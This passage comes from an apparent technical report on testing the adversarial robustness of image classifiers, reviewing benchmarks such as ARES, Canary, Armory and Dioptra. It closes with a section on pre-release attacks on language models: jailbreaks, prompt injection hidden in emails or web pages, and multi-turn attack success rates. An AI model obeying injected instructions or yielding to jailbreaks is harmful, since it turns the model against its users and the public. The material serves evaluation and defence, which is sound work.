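The platform should report 60% for the strongest surrogate and 85% for the other, name both surrogates, and describe their training. It should also report the worst-case robust accuracy over both attacks, which could be from 53% to 60%.

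Both benchmarks assume that the surrogate and target share a training set. Outsiders may not have the firm's training data, so it is fair to report scores for public and matched surrogates separately. The lower score still belongs in the report, because a leak or a similar public data set could give an attacker a close match. Sitawarin and colleagues also point out that an attacker with a few queries can use them to pick a good surrogate.

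### Pretrained models and shared backbones

A target and its surrogate can have similar weights as well as the same architecture. If a firm fine-tuned its model from a public pretrained network, called the backbone, an attacker can download that backbone and get most of the target's design and often something close to its weights.

In TransferAttackEval, plain PGD attacks built on ResNet-50 succeeded on 98% to 100% of images against three defences that only preprocess the input, for instance by rounding its pixel values. Their success rate on the undefended networks was no higher than 79.6%. This is probably because the defended classifier was the same ResNet-50 on which the attacks were built. If so, the result is little evidence of how these defences would perform in front of a different network.

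Pretrained models with the same architecture can differ in how well they work as surrogates. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but were trained differently. In TA-Bench, one attack designed for transformers reduced the targets' accuracy to 35.93% with ViT-B as the surrogate, 18.61% with DeiT-B and 24.70% with BEiT-B. A platform that uses only one public backbone as a surrogate therefore doesn't test attacks built on the others.

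Benchmarks have been slow to adapt. Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison still uses ResNet-50, a design about ten years old, as its default surrogate. Its low success rates against transformers probably make them look safer than they would be against an attacker who downloads a transformer. Sitawarin and colleagues used a broader set in their CIFAR tests, including CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and fine-tuned versions of ViT and BEiT. For a fine-tuned target, the most informative surrogate is its own backbone, tested alongside other public models. (Hostile prompts can also transfer between language models.)

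### PubDef

PubDef is a training method that Sitawarin and colleagues designed for attackers who can download public models but can't train their own or send many queries. The developer first makes adversarial examples on a few public models, then trains the target to minimise

L(f_θ(x), y) + Σ π_i · L(f_θ(x′_i), y)

where x′_i is the image altered by attack i and π_i is the weight given to that attack. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the altered images stay fixed, which cuts the cost of a 50-epoch run roughly in half.

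The team tested PubDef against 24 public surrogates and 11 attacks. The table compares it with the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture on RobustBench. The transfer figures are for the most successful of the 264 surrogate-attack pairs.

| Data set | Undefended, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, transfer | PubDef, clean | PubDef, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
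| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 68.8% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 36.2% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The undefended models scored 0% against the strongest transfer attack. Elsewhere the paper gives PubDef's ImageNet figure as 62% or 62.3%. Worst-case robust accuracy would be lower than the table's nonzero scores, because the table uses the best single attack for a whole data set.

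PubDef generalises surprisingly well. It was trained on three or four surrogates, all attacked with PGD, but testing it on every other combination of surrogate and attack lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The choice of surrogates mattered a great deal, because leaving out the one trained to handle accidental image damage such as blur lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 31.7 points.

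PubDef loses this protection when the attacker has more access. A white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Square Attack reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 55.2% with 100 queries and 8.8% with 1,000. The adversarially trained model still had 67.3% accuracy after 1,000 queries.

Adding random noise to the inputs raised PubDef's accuracy after 1,000 queries to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of the adversarially trained model with the same noise. BlackboxBench's results for random noise suggest that this gain may not last with more queries.

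PubDef's robustness also depends on the perturbation budget. Its ImageNet version was built for 4/255, and GAPF fooled it on 99.3% of images at the 16/255 budget used in TransferAttackEval. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test generator attacks like GAPF, so its effect at 4/255 is unknown. They recommend PubDef only where the owner can keep the weights secret, and warn that a well-funded attacker could get around it by training a private surrogate.

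## Reading the three scores together on ARES and Canary

The owner of a PubDef model could truthfully advertise its transfer score and omit that it fails completely under white-box attack. A buyer is safer with a platform that runs all three kinds of attack on the same model, as the academic platforms ARES and Canary do for image classifiers. Comparing the three scores can also reveal that one of the tests went wrong.

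### The ARES benchmark

*ARES* (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety) is a Python library from Tsinghua University. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 16 models with 15 attacks. According to the supplement to the 2020 conference version, they wrote their own software because each existing tool had fewer than ten of those attacks, and most of the available ones were white-box.

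The benchmark has five white-box attacks, four transfer attacks, four query attacks that use confidence values and two query attacks that use only the label. Three methods count twice, as white-box and as transfer attacks. The benchmark includes targeted and untargeted attacks, under L-infinity and L2 budgets. Eight models classify CIFAR-10 images and eight classify ImageNet photographs, with one undefended model in each group. Where a defence hid its gradient, the researchers adapted the white-box attacks to it.

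The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under untargeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Each figure is for the most successful single attack of its kind. The query attacks all use confidence values and make at most 20,000 queries.

| Defence | Clean | White-box | Query | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 48.6% | 70.0% |
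| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 80.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 58.9% |
| RSE (random noise inside the network) | 86.1% | 23.5% | 48.6% | 59.8% |
| ADP (several networks trained to differ) | 94.1% | 12.2% | 2.4% | 70.4% |

The undefended model scores as well as the adversarially trained ones against transfer attacks. The surrogate was also adversarially trained, which may be why the attack images made with it barely reduced an ordinary network's accuracy. The white-box scores distinguish the models much better.

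Randomness helps RSE against query attacks. RSE kept 79.7% accuracy under NES, compared with 65.5% for PGD adversarial training. Dong and colleagues think the random predictions spoil the attacker's gradient estimates. But the two defences tied at 48.6% under NATTACK, which learns where adversarial examples are likely to lie around an image, and RSE was far behind under white-box attack. A platform that ran only NES would have ranked RSE higher, even though it is the weaker defence.

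### Robustness curves

All the figures in that table are for one budget. Dong and colleagues prefer to plot accuracy against ε, which takes less work than it might seem. For each image i, let d_i be the size of the smallest change that fools the model, or zero if the model is wrong to begin with. Then

RA(ε) = (1/n) Σ 1[d_i > ε]

so one set of distances gives the whole curve. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 20, in units of 1/255. Clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255.

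Some attacks search directly for the smallest change that fools the model. For attacks that work within a fixed budget, Dong and colleagues run a binary search on each image. For example, if the attack succeeds at 16/255, they try 8/255, and if it fails at 8/255, they try 12/255. Both methods can miss a smaller change that would also succeed, so the true curve may lie lower.

They also plot accuracy against attack strength, measured in steps or queries. If one model's accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps and another's after 100, the second model is harder to attack.

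Researchers have been slow to publish such curves. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counts 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 of which gave results for only one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) still described the fixed budget as standard practice and argued that evaluations should be based on the curve instead.

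### When the ranking changes

Two models' accuracy curves can cross, as Dong and colleagues found when TRADES was more accurate than PGD adversarial training under white-box attack at an ε of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The reversal probably matters little in practice, because 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the budget that both models were trained for. Carlini and colleagues say that a budget of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

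*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, a later study from the same group, has a more troubling case, in which two models swap ranks when the attack budget changes. The study covers 55 ImageNet models and plots curves for the white-box tests, using AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The two models are both ResNet-152 networks with adversarial training. The first was trained at a budget of 4/255, and the second was trained at 16/255 and also filters noise from its internal features. The first is ahead by 46.7% to 41.0% when tested at 4/255, but the second is ahead at 8/255. Testers use both of these budgets on ImageNet, so a seller could pick the one that favours its model.

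The gap also depends on the attack. At 4/255, the same two networks are 0.8 points apart under 100 steps of PGD and 5.7 points apart under AutoAttack.

In 2021, one team reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, while another found no advantage. A later study traces the disagreement to the different noise budgets the two teams used. In its own tests, the best transformer scored 62.3% and the best convolutional network 60.1%.

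The adversarially trained models that did well under white-box attack generally did well under transfer attack too. The study has no separate test of query attacks, so its results don't show whether the same holds for them.

### Canary's test of 15 models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CANARY*, did include query attacks. Their platform, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, offers 15 white-box and 15 black-box attacks. They ran 20 of these on 15 ImageNet models, using eight white-box, eight black-box and four transfer methods. The transfer methods also work as white-box attacks when the tester runs them on the target itself, so counting them in both groups gives 12 white-box and 12 black-box attacks.

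Canary collects up to 26 measures, including how often the model errs, how far its confidence moves and how visible the altered pixels are. It turns them into scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam board can't simply count right answers when some questions are harder than others, so it estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the models are the candidates and the attacks are the questions. In the simplest version of the theory, a model of robustness θ withstands an attack of difficulty b with probability

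P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model withstands an attack half the time when its robustness equals the attack's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its robustness is one unit higher. Canary estimates these values by repeated random sampling and gives each model one white-box and one black-box score from 0 to 1. The table lists some of these scores with the average share of altered images each model got wrong.

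| Model | Clean accuracy | White-box errors | White-box score | Black-box errors | Black-box score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.0% | 82.1% | 1.00 | 32.9% | 0.93 |
| Inception v3 | 79.1% | 90.3% | 0.99 | 39.1% | 1.00 |
| ViT | 73.9% | 86.8% | 0.76 | 50.7% | 0.36 |
| MNASNet | 77.0% | 91.2% | 0.38 | 49.0% | 0.52 |
| ResNet | 74.4% | 96.5% | 0.38 | 49.9% | 0.55 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.0% | 91.6% | 0.31 | 37.8% | 0.76 |
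| SqueezeNet | 54.8% | 98.4% | 0.07 | 74.9% | 0.00 |

The main finding is that results vary widely, both between models under the same attack and between attacks on the same model. ViT has the third-best white-box score of the 15 models but the 11th-best black-box score. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ranks tenth under white-box attack and fourth under black-box attack. DeepFool, a white-box attack, fooled the models on 99.9% of images, while a query-based genetic search fooled them on 22.0%.

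In the transfer tests, the variance-tuning attack succeeded 62.1% of the time, while the other three succeeded between 33% and 39% of the time. It also computed about 2,000 gradients per image, compared with 100 to 300 for the others, so part of its lead may come from the extra computation. Zhao and colleagues raised the same problem with earlier comparisons.

Canary sets a separate perturbation budget for each attack, raising it until the error rate stops climbing noticeably, then lowering it as far as it can without reducing the error rate much. I-FGSM, a white-box attack much like PGD, changed no pixel by more than about 1/255 and caused errors on 96.9% of images. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, caused errors on only 51.2%, though its largest pixel change averaged about 48/255. It had about 200 queries per image, roughly enough for its first round. Canary's method is a reasonable way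 to see what each attack can do, but we can't learn much about the model by subtracting a black-box error rate from a white-box one.

### What one number hides

The scale runs from the worst to the best of the 15 models tested, so EfficientNetV2 scored 1.00 despite misclassifying 82.1% of its white-box test images. Adding one strong adversarially trained model could lower every other score without any change to the other models.

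Models with equal scores can also have different results. ResNet and MNASNet both score 0.38 under white-box attack, although ResNet made errors on 96.5% of images and MNASNet on 91.2%, so the other measures in the score must have offset the difference. MNASNet is better for a buyer who cares only about wrong answers.

*CANARY* lists the assumptions behind the method, one of which is that a single underlying trait explains all of a model's results. Fitting white-box and black-box scores separately partly meets this assumption, but the black-box score still combines query and transfer attacks, and PubDef's results show that robustness to the two can differ widely. Another assumption is that, for a model of given ability, the result on one attack doesn't affect the result on another. Several of the white-box attacks are closely related to PGD, so a model that masks its gradients from one of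 them will probably do well against all of them, and the score will count the same weakness in the test several times.

A plain average has the same problem in a form that is easier to see. These two models are invented:

| Model | White-box | Query | Transfer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| B | 10% | 86% | 90% | 62% |

B may well be the better choice behind an API that keeps its weights secret and limits queries. On a phone, where anyone can extract the weights, B would fail on nine images out of ten. The average is the same because it doesn't reflect who the attacker is, which the buyer needs to know.

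*AI-Compass* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) plots results on a radar chart, with a separate axis for each kind, rather than relying on one number. The tool combines white-box and transfer attacks with tests of interpretability and neuron analysis. The interpretability tests use insertion and deletion scores to check explanations of the model's answers. A deletion test removes the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. The neuron analysis prunes neurons that seem redundant and measures how robustness and interpretability change. The tool handles image classification, object detection and text classification. The extra axes may help a developer find out why a model fails, but neither result should offset a poor attack score, because a clear explanation of a wrong answer doesn't make the model harder to fool.

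### The consistency checks

Keeping the scores separate has another benefit, which is that they can expose a faulty test. Carlini and colleagues give several relations that must hold if the attacks are working:

- White-box attacks succeed at least as often as black-box attacks.
- A larger budget never helps the model, since every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.
- With an unlimited budget, accuracy falls to zero, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class.
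- An attack of many steps does at least as well as an attack of one step.

Published results break these rules fairly often. In the ARES table, three of the six models have lower accuracy under query attack than under white-box attack. The gap for TRADES is one point, so the white-box attack was probably just short of its best. ADP kept 12.2% accuracy under the white-box attacks but only 2.4% under NATTACK, so most of the accuracy left after the white-box attacks was not real robustness. ADP still passes the unlimited-budget check, because the accuracy of all eight CIFAR-10 models fell to zero under many-step white-box attacks as the budget grew.

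One result in the later ImageNet study breaks the last rule. The largest XCiT model, a transformer, has 55.7% accuracy under a one-step attack but 57.1% under 100 steps of PGD. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, PGD stalled on some images. AutoAttack lowered the same model's accuracy to 49.6%.

The budget check does not work on a robustness curve drawn by finding one smallest adversarial distance for each image and counting how many exceed ε. Such a curve cannot rise as ε grows, even if the attack is faulty. To learn whether an attack gets worse with a larger budget, the tester has to run it separately at several budgets and compare the results.

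Carlini and colleagues want testers to apply the first check to each image as well as to the totals. A white-box attack could fool the model on more images overall than the query attack does, yet fail on some images where the query attack succeeds. There should be very few such images, and if there are many, they are the best place to look for the fault.

### A model that scores 71%, 48% and 60%

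Suppose a platform tests a classifier on 1,000 images, with the same norm and budget throughout. The model classifies 710 correctly under white-box attack, 480 under query attack and 600 under transfer attack. The higher white-box score does not show that the model is strongest against the best-informed attacker.

That can't be true, because someone with the weights can run the model on their own computer, send it unlimited queries and carry out the same query attack. The best white-box attack would therefore leave the model right on at most 480 images. At least 230 images survived the white-box test and fell to the query attack, so the 71% score is too high because the white-box attack failed. Gradient masking is the usual explanation, though bad settings or a bug would produce the same result.

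True robust accuracy on these images is at most 48%, because the tester has a permitted input that the model misclassifies for each of the other 520. A platform that averaged the three scores would report 59.7%, nearly 12 points above that limit.

Before concluding that the white-box attack is at fault, the tester should check that the query test was fair. The tester should measure the change in each saved image from the query attack against the budget, then run the images through the model again. A pixel-scale error could have given the query attacker a larger ε. The tester should also confirm that both attacks faced the same model, with the same resizing and the same firewall setting.

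If the 48% is confirmed, the tester starts with the 230 images. For a few of them, the tester plots the loss at each step of the white-box attack and compares the final loss with the loss on the image that the query attack found. A higher loss on the query attack's image means that the white-box attack was maximising the right quantity but failed to raise it far enough. If the query attack's image has a lower loss even though the model mislabels it, the white-box attack was probably maximising the wrong quantity. The shape of the plot helps narrow down the fault further.

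| What the tester sees | Likely fault | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| The loss never moves | The gradient is zero, because of rounding or very large logits | Skip the rounding when computing the gradient, or switch to the DLR loss |
| The loss jumps up and down | The step size is too large | The same attack with smaller steps |
| The loss is still rising at the end | The attack stopped too early | Twice as many steps, until the score stops falling |
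| The loss differs between runs from the same starting point | The model uses randomness | An attack that averages the gradient over many runs |
| Some random starts succeed and others fail | The attack gets stuck | At least ten random starts per image |

The tester should also attack an undefended version of the same network. If the white-box attack fails on that version too, the cause is most likely an error in the code or something other than the defence, such as an unusual layer. The tester can also use the undefended version as the surrogate for a second transfer attack, which often works against defences that mask gradients.

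Carlini and colleagues suggest a cruder test that needs no gradients. It involves trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If these changes produce adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed, that attack needs to be improved.

Suppose the fault was a vanishing gradient, and the model still classifies 410 of the 1,000 images correctly under the attack with DLR loss. The white-box, query and transfer scores are now 41%, 48% and 60%, which is the expected order. If the query and transfer attacks together fool the model on ten of those 410 images, worst-case robust accuracy is 40%, and this figure should be published beside the three separate scores. If the model had classified 520 images correctly under the repaired attack, the attack would still be failing, because 52% is above the limit of 48%.

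Even scores of 41%, 48% and 60% could overstate the model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checks are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defence could pass them all. Three weak attacks can produce scores in the expected order, so a model with an unusual defence still needs testing with an adaptive attack.

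## Armory, Dioptra and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The code released with a research paper on a new attack often runs only on the researchers' own models. Before an inspection platform can use the attack, someone has to rewrite the code to run on any model, with settings that another tester can repeat. Three open-source projects help with this. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of attacks and defences, Armory runs complete evaluations with them, and Dioptra manages and records experiments.

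IBM started ART and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. The library grows by adding methods from individual research papers. The release notes for *ART 1.19.0*, for instance, list two new attacks and a new detector of adversarial examples.

### The wrapper around the model

ART wraps each model in an object called an estimator so that every attack can call the same methods. The estimator for a PyTorch classifier has one method that returns the model's predictions and another that returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. PGD uses the gradient at every step, while HopSkipJump uses only the predictions.

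A simpler wrapper, BlackBoxClassifier, contains only a prediction function, which can call a remote API. If a tester runs PGD on this wrapper, ART stops with an error because the wrapper provides no gradients. The kind of test therefore depends on the wrapper and the commands the attack uses.

| Test | Model the attack works on | Commands it uses | Model that is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Target | Gradients and predictions | Target |
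| Query | Target | Predictions | Target |
| Transfer | Surrogate | Gradients and predictions | Target |

The wrapper doesn't enforce a query budget. The maximum-evaluations setting for HopSkipJump in ART applies to each gradient estimate, not to the whole attack. With the default 50 steps, the estimates alone take about 24,000 queries per image. A tester who wants a limit of 10,000 queries has to count the calls to the prediction function.

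### One run in Armory

Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, developed Armory for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each run starts from a configuration file that specifies the model, data, attack, defence and settings. Armory launches a container, a software package that runs the same way on different computers, and saves the results in an output folder. Its attacks and defences all follow ART's format, so a tester can swap one for another by editing the file.

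Armory's *Scenarios* describes a test of a classifier for overhead photographs, which has these parts:

- **Model:** a DenseNet-121 network, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on overhead photographs.
- **Data:** RESISC-45, which has 45 kinds of scene and about 100 test images of each.
- **Attack:** either a universal perturbation, meaning a single change that has to work on every image, or a universal patch covering at most 25% of the image.
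- **Defence:** JPEG compression of the input at quality 50.
- **Metric:** accuracy, along with the size of the change and the computing cost.
- **Record:** a file of metrics and, if the tester asks for it, the altered images with the correct answer and the model's output for each.

The last item lets a tester calculate worst-case robust accuracy across several attacks. The published accuracies are:

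| | Clean | Universal perturbation | Universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93% | 6% | 23% |
| JPEG compression | 92% | 40% | 21% |

Compression seems to help a great deal against the universal perturbation when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The testers made the altered images on the undefended model and then ran them through the defended one, so the attack didn't account for the compression. An adaptive attack might push the 40% score much lower.

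### Defenders and attackers in GARD

Armory was part of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme for which DARPA invited proposals in 2019. DARPA's *GARD* states that existing defences work only against particular attacks and that researchers often evaluate them with simplistic measures. In the programme, defence teams received a trained baseline model, which they could replace, and separate evaluators then ran white-box, black-box and adaptive attacks on the defended model.

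For the black-box attacks, the evaluators held back a surrogate model or data set so the defenders couldn't tune their defenses to it. In the speaker-recognition test, a model that takes raw audio as input served as the surrogate for one that uses spectrograms, and vice versa.

This arrangement removes the temptation to attack one's own defence gently, but it doesn't make every score comparable. In Armory's overhead-photograph test, evaluators judge for themselves the largest change a person would miss at a quick glance, so two careful evaluators could choose different budgets and give the same defence different scores.

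Google Research contributed a set of "test dummies", which DARPA (2021) describes as defences known to be broken, for researchers to practise on. They would also be useful for checking a platform, because if it gives a broken defence a high score, the fault is in the platform's attack.

Matt Turek of DARPA, which funded GARD, told The Debrief that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns, though he was referring to research systems. According to a March 2025 notice in SAM Daily (2025) for SABER, a later programme, the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

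### Speech and video

Armory's speech tests measure the perturbation budget as a signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the added noise, and at 40 decibels, 10,000 times. The usual metric is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, an untargeted PGD attack at 20 decibels raised the error rate of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech 2 from 0.10 to 0.46 over 100 recordings. Compressing the sound to MP3 first raised both error rates slightly, to 0.13 before the attack and 0.53 after it.

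Word error rate can be low even when a transcript reverses the speaker's meaning. Turning "he is a good person" into "he is a bad person" changes one word in five, an error rate of 0.2. Armory therefore also measures how often the transcript contradicts the speaker. With no defence, a targeted attack at 40 decibels raised that share from 5% to 53%. MP3 compression held it to 34%, but at 20 decibels the share reached 96% even with compression.

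The video test shows how much a defence's score can depend on the attack. It uses 100 clips, a target model that recognises human actions, and video compression as the defence. Clean accuracy is 92% to 93% in every row.

| Attack | No defence | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Frame saliency, ε = 0.004 | 0% | 81% |
| Frame saliency, ε = 0.015 | 0% | 23% |
| Altered border, 10% of the frame | 0% | 3% |
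| PGD patch, 10% of the frame | 2% | 1% |

Frame saliency makes small changes, starting with the frames that affect the model most. Compression erases many changes of that size, but it can't erase a patch. A seller could truthfully quote 81%, although worst-case robust accuracy over these four attacks is at most 1%.

### Patches on object detectors

RAND points out that attackers can rarely add noise directly to someone else's camera. They can put up a poster, though, so physical tests often use a patch, which covers a limited area but may have any colours.

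The score for an object detector is usually mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses real objects or reports false ones. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* includes a test on 20 overhead street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator.

| Attack | Defence | mAP before | mAP after | False objects per image after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
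| Robust DPatch | None | 0.65 | 0.43 | 16.9 |
| Adversarial Patch | None | 0.65 | 0.05 | 56.1 |
| Robust DPatch | JPEG | 0.59 | 0.40 | 9.0 |
| Adversarial Patch | JPEG | 0.59 | Not available | Not available |

A later edition of Armory's *Scenarios* gives a likely reason for the gap between the attacks. Unlike Robust DPatch, Adversarial Patch can compute gradients through the step that fits the patch into the scene. The attacks also used different step sizes and numbers of steps, which may have contributed to the gap.

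The last row is blank because Armory's JPEG code isn't fully differentiable. Under the one attack that ran on both versions, the defended detector did slightly worse than the undefended one. Comparing the defended 0.40 with the undefended 0.05 would wrongly suggest that compression works, because the two scores don't come from the same attack.

All these patches are digital. For *APRICOT* (2019), 20 volunteers took more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. The patches are meant to make three detectors report absent objects from ten classes. The photographs include real glare, distance and awkward angles, but nobody can adapt the patches in them to a new defence. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, also note that the photographs have incomplete labels and that some patches don't work on every model.

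Researchers also have to choose what counts as a successful attack on APRICOT. *PAD* (2024), a paper on a patch defence, requires a confidence of 0.30 and an overlap of 0.10 with the patch. With a higher confidence threshold, fewer attacks on the same photographs would count as successes.

A successor, DAPRICOT, uses simulated CARLA scenes with green screens, so that a tester can insert a new patch for each target and adjust its colours to match the lighting. PGD patches in these scenes made the detector report the attacker's chosen object 99% of the time, with or without JPEG compression.

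Liu and colleagues went further and had CARLA render the patch as part of the scene, with the same shadows and reflections as everything else. They used the simulator to test a defence that removes the patch along with the background. The defence worked with a still camera but largely failed when the camera moved slightly.

Later tests with printed patches suggest that digital results are a fair guide to physical ones, with exceptions. In *ARMOR* (2026), a study of aerial detection, a printed patch was nearly as effective as the digital one. With the printed patch, an undefended detector's confidence in the target object was 0.01, compared with 0.75 for the defended model.

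*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 frames taken with a phone. Most defences that did well in digital tests also did well on the printed patch, but PAD fell behind several others because it mistook people for patches. Average precision was 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, and the defences did better in brighter light. Physical robustness scores should therefore be reported with the camera angles and lighting.

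### Faults that inflate robust accuracy

The best-documented fault is leaving part of the system out of the gradient path. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, recreated 20 scenes from GARD's seventh evaluation and let CARLA render the patches. Its renderer has no usable gradient, so they calculated the picture for each attack step as

r(x + δ) + stop[ c(x + δ) − r(x + δ) ]

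Here x is the original patch, δ is the change to it, c is CARLA's full rendering, and r is a simple differentiable rendering that only puts the patch in perspective. The two r terms cancel, so the model receives exactly what CARLA produces. "Stop" makes the software treat the bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient comes only from r.

| Attack on the patch | Includes the renderer? | Average precision |
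|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.29% |
| Any colours allowed | No | 38.73% |
| Any colours allowed | Yes | 0.00% |
| At most 8/255 per value | Yes | 4.22% |

The two attacks with unlimited colours used the same optimiser and step size, and both ran for 500 steps. A tester who left out the renderer would have reported that the detector's score fell by less than five points, when it could fall to zero.

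Xu and colleagues found the same effect with printed images. They used six photographs, and the classifier got five right before any attack. An ordinary PGD attack at 8/255 fooled the classifier on all six on the computer, but the classifier got three right after the researchers printed and photographed the attacked images. When they printed and photographed the images at every step of the attack and used the results to guide it, the classifier got none right. Six images are too few for an accuracy score, and the experiments took 113 printouts, so a simulator is more practical for routine inspection.

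By default, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) passes the gradient unchanged through an input-cleaning defence, much as Xu and colleagues did for the printer. This helps only if the tester puts the defence inside the wrapper given to the attack.

Testers can also get the input range wrong. Many models normalise their inputs by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. Armory's settings for the overhead-photograph model list standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tester applied a budget of 8/255 after normalisation, the real change would be only about 1.5/255, and the model would look far more robust than it is. Conversely, an ε of 8 on pixels that run from 0 to 1 lets the attacker replace the whole picture. The tester can catch both mistakes by converting the saved images back to ordinary pixels and measuring the largest change.

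A test of a randomised defence also goes wrong if the attack doesn't average its gradients. Averaging 20 gradients cuts their random noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. When Croce and Hein did this, one defence's robust accuracy fell to half its published figure. The tester should also repeat the final prediction, because one correct answer by chance can make a successful attack look like a failure.

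### Dioptra

NIST's Dioptra software manages experiments but doesn't prescribe a test. NIST's *Dioptra* lists three kinds of user: developers testing their own models, buyers testing a model before they acquire it, and auditors. Users can control the software through a web page, a Python program or any other software that uses its interface.

A Dioptra user supplies Python functions that load the data, run the attack and calculate the score, then joins them into a workflow. Each run is a job with its own parameters. Dioptra saves a snapshot of the components and keeps the history of inputs, so if a second run changes only ε from 4/255 to 8/255, the record shows that nothing else changed. Researchers can also swap in other data sets, models, attacks and defences, according to Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*.

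The user still has to choose the threat model, the budgets, the surrogate and the passing score. Two auditors who choose differently could both use Dioptra correctly and report scores of 80% and 20% for the same model. A third person could find out why from their records, but could not do the same from the descriptions SenseTime and Ant have published.

### The three projects in 2026

Dioptra seems to be the most active of the three. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reported that Dioptra left its trial phase in July 2024. By May 2026 it had reached version 1.1.0 and was still being developed.

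The original Armory is obsolete. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* reproduces a notice that reserves it for GARD participants and directs everyone else to a successor, armory-library. The successor grew out of JATIC, a Pentagon testing project, and records every parameter and metric in MLflow, a standard experiment tracker. Two Six Labs' *Open source strategy* explains that armory-library's version numbers give the year and month. DepScope's *armory-library* listed version 24.6.1 in May 2026, when that release was almost two years old.

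ART is still widely known, but its development has slowed. Cankurt, in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, counts more than 55 attacks in the toolbox and dates version 1.20.1 to July 2025. That version was still the newest release in June 2026, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Platforms that rely on ART will have to add newer attacks themselves.

Inspection platforms also need to protect the computer that runs the tests. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in one ART component, present up to version 1.20.1, that lets a malicious model file run its own code when the component loads it for a robustness evaluation. A platform that accepts models from outsiders should load only the weights, on an isolated machine.

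## Adversarial tests of language models before release

A language model writes free text, so its output can't be checked against a set of correct labels as an image classifier's can. Before release, developers mostly want to know whether an attacker can make the model do something it should refuse. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get harmful help from the model. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for the user.

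Adversarial tests of language models use the same white-box, black-box and transfer attackers as image tests, but with prompts in place of altered images. The perturbation budget and correct label used in image tests don't apply. Attacks can also span several turns of a conversation.

### No agreed budget

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) explain in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of jailbreaks, that the usual perturbation budget, ε, doesn't apply. A jailbreaker has no original input to stay close to and can use any text that produces the harmful reply, so a tester can't plot accuracy against ε.

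Testers can limit the attacker's effort, measured in prompts, turns, computing time or money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses money. The testers needed $58 to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain they tried, and $24 was enough for the cyber domain alone. They found no universal jailbreak (one that works across all the domains) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one in the same way would probably cost more than $14,000.

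A price is easy to understand, and a gap of more than 240 times is too large to dismiss as noise. But the price applies to only one method of attack, and a better method might cost far less than $14,000. The testers say their result does not certify safety. Because the price of a query changes over time, a platform that reports the cost of an attack in dollars should also report the number of queries.

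The number of turns can matter as much as the number of prompts. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single prompts with longer conversations on 15 models. In conversations, the attack success rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Cisco sells AI security products and so has some interest in alarming figures, but it also reports that the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was 34.74 points lower in conversations.

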